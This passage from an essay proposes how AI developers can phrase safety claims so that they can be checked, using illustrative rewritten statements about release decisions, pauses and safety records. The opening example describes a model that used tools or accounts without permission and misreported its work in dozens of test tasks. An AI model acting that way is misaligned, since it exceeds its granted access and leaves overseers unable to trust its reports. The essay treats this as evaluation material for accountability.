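> On 27 September we cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. We had given it and GPT-6 Astra the same 1,000 office and programming tasks, with the safeguards that customers would have had. GPT-6.1 used tools or accounts without permission in 31 tasks, compared with 8 for GPT-6, and misreported its work in 54, compared with 20. Our limits, set on 1 September, were 10 and 25 tasks respectively. We expect customers to have fewer files changed or exposed than if we had released the model on schedule. Cancelling the release doesn't prevent accidents in our own research, where we will keep using the base model. We also wanted to avoid more bad publicity after the Hugging Face attack. We are 90% confident that outsiders who repeat the tests will find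 GPT-6.1 over both limits. We will release a retrained version if it stays within both limits on 1,000 new tasks that its trainers haven't seen, and we will report on our progress by 31 January. METR can read the test logs and the dated messages about the decision.

This statement includes all ten items and is short enough for a blog post. It could also turn out to be false in several ways. METR might repeat the tests and find that GPT-6.1 overstepped in 9 tasks, not 31. The messages might show that someone had cancelled the release before the results came in. Or OpenAI might release a later model that misreports its work in 60 tasks, without explaining why the limit of 25 no longer applies.

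The confidence figure is about the repeated tests because somebody can run them. OpenAI could instead have said it was 90% confident that the release would have harmed customers, but nobody could check that claim because the release never happened.

### Rewriting "if we pause, less careful developers will lead"

This statement is harder to rewrite because it predicts what other companies would do in a situation that may never arise. It also matters because Anthropic relied on a version of it when it dropped its pledge to pause. In its short form, it doesn't specify who the less careful developers are, how long the pause would be or what it means to lead.

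Suppose that a leading company wanted to make the claim in December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's July grades are real, but everything else in this version is illustrative:

> If we stop training new models for six months from 1 January 2027, we will lose our lead to a less careful developer, meaning xAI or DeepSeek, which both got an F in the Future of Life Institute's July index. An outside evaluator gives every company's best public model the same private test each month. Ours now scores 60, xAI's 48 and DeepSeek's 45. We are 70% confident that if we stop, one of them will score above 60 by 30 June; if neither does, we were wrong.

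The company can test much of this without pausing. Its December model will still score 60 in June, so the evaluator can compare the rivals' new models with that score even if the company has released a better model by then. If xAI gained 1.5 points a month, it would reach 57 by the end of June, so the company would have kept its lead through a six-month pause. It would have lost it during a year-long pause, because xAI would have reached 66.

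A pause might also change how fast the rivals improve. They might speed up by hiring the company's frustrated engineers and attracting its investors, or slow down because they would be under less pressure and have no newer model to learn from. To pass 60 within six months, xAI would have to gain more than 2 points a month. So if its normal pace is 1.5, the company must believe that its pause would speed xAI up by more than a third. That claim is much more specific than the original, and people who know the industry can argue about whether it is plausible.

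Only a real pause can test that part, and companies have already missed some chances to test it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI later said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models had hurt its competitive position. If OpenAI had recorded beforehand how far ahead it was and how far it expected to fall back, outsiders could now compare the prediction with the result.

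A shared measure of the gap between rivals' models would help. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, and suggests using it alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). To compare models, rivals would have to publish scores on the same text. Even then, a model that predicts text slightly better isn't necessarily better at hacking or research, so a company shouldn't use perplexity alone to decide who is leading.

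The statement also implies that the world would be more dangerous if xAI or DeepSeek led, which needs its own prediction. The company might say it is 80% confident that either of them would, if it led, release its best model without publishing tests for biological weapons within 30 days. If xAI took the lead and published good tests on the day of release, that would count against the company's view of xAI. An F in the index isn't enough to show that a company would be more dangerous in the lead, because a company can get a low grade partly for disclosing little.

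### Rewriting "we take safety seriously"

No observation could count against this statement, and adding a number to it wouldn't help. "We are 95% confident that we take safety seriously" is worse than the original. The company should replace it with something that it did when safety was inconvenient. For example, with illustrative figures:

> In 2026 our safety team reviewed nine planned launches and objected to three. We cancelled one, delayed one by five weeks, and went ahead with the third against the team's advice. From January the head of the team can stop any launch. Only the board can overrule that decision, and it must publish its reasons within seven days. Our outside auditor can read every objection.

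This statement would be false if the auditor found a fourth objection. Some readers will conclude from the third launch that the company doesn't take safety seriously enough, and they might be right. But admitting to that launch makes the rest of the statement more believable, and a company that had ignored all three objections couldn't truthfully have written it.

The statement doesn't need all ten items, because it describes a year's record rather than the reason for a single decision. A company with nothing of this kind to report would do better to leave the sentence out.

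### Objections to the list

Wintle and colleagues note that many organisations prefer words to numbers because they worry about false precision. An executive who says "73%" may have done no calculation. The executive can avoid implying such precision by giving a range, as Kent did. "Between 40% and 90%" makes it obvious that the speaker doesn't know much, whereas "likely" can hide it. Ranges also seem to work without words. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people in which numerical ranges conveyed the intended meaning better than words alone. But a range doesn't improve the estimate itself, so the speaker should also say whether it comes from tests, past cases or a guess.

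Companies may also game the measure by training a model on tasks like those in the test until it passes. Using new tasks that the trainers haven't seen makes this harder, as does having an outsider choose them. A company could still talk only about the hazards on which it does well, so the statement should include evidence against its claim. The list answers this objection least well, because outsiders may not know what a company has left out.

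Secrecy is a legitimate concern mostly for the detailed account of the evidence, which may help an attacker in a way that a review date or an evaluator's name won't. The company can show the sensitive part to people who work on its premises. OpenAI announced such arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. The rules cover a secure workspace and "responsible disclosure periods", which usually means time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. The company could then say publicly that the details are secret, who has seen them and when it expects to release them.

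When a model is attacking another company's computers, its developer has no time to write down its reasons before acting. But it can write many of them in advance. According to 卜, OpenAI's September guidelines call for training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time. The hazard, the threshold and the decision are all in the rule before the emergency begins. If the hazard is one it didn't foresee, the company could announce the decision and the suspected hazard at once, and the rest within two weeks. It should mark anything it worked out afterwards, since people easily persuade themselves that they knew it all along.

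The most difficult objection is that good judgement is often hard to explain. An experienced tester may suspect that a model has a hidden fault without being able to point to a result, and may be right. If companies could act only on reasons that fit the list, they might ignore such testers. So a company should be free to withhold a model on a hunch, as long as it says that it is acting on one. It might say: "Our most experienced tester distrusts this model. None of our tests shows a fault. We will wait six weeks while she looks for one." If she finds nothing in that time, the company has to decide again. Over several years, it can also compare her hunches with the faults later found in the models. If she was right about eight models out of ten, the company has good evidence for trusting her hunches, even if she can never explain them.

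### Claims to label as untestable

Some claims still won't fit this vocabulary, and a company shouldn't add a percentage or a date to make them look checkable. Most claims that safety was the only reason for a decision don't fit, since even complete records don't show everything people were thinking. A company that says its decision prevented a particular catastrophe usually can't show that there would have been one. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes a bet that the world is safer with Anthropic, rather than someone else, among the leading AI developers, but no one can observe the alternative to check.

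Executives can still make these claims, and they can use a rough number to show how strongly they believe them. But "I think there is a 20% chance of disaster" is a personal estimate, and they shouldn't present it beside test results as if they had obtained both in the same way.

The label should also cover no more than it has to. "We would have released the model if it had passed" is partly testable, because dated messages can contradict it. "Rivals would have behaved worse than we did" may become testable when those rivals take the lead. A company that called either claim a matter of opinion would be avoiding checks that somebody could carry out.

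When executives can't state a safety reason in a form that could fail, it is enough for them to say, "We believe the world is safer with us at the front, but we can't name anything that would show by 2030 that we were wrong."
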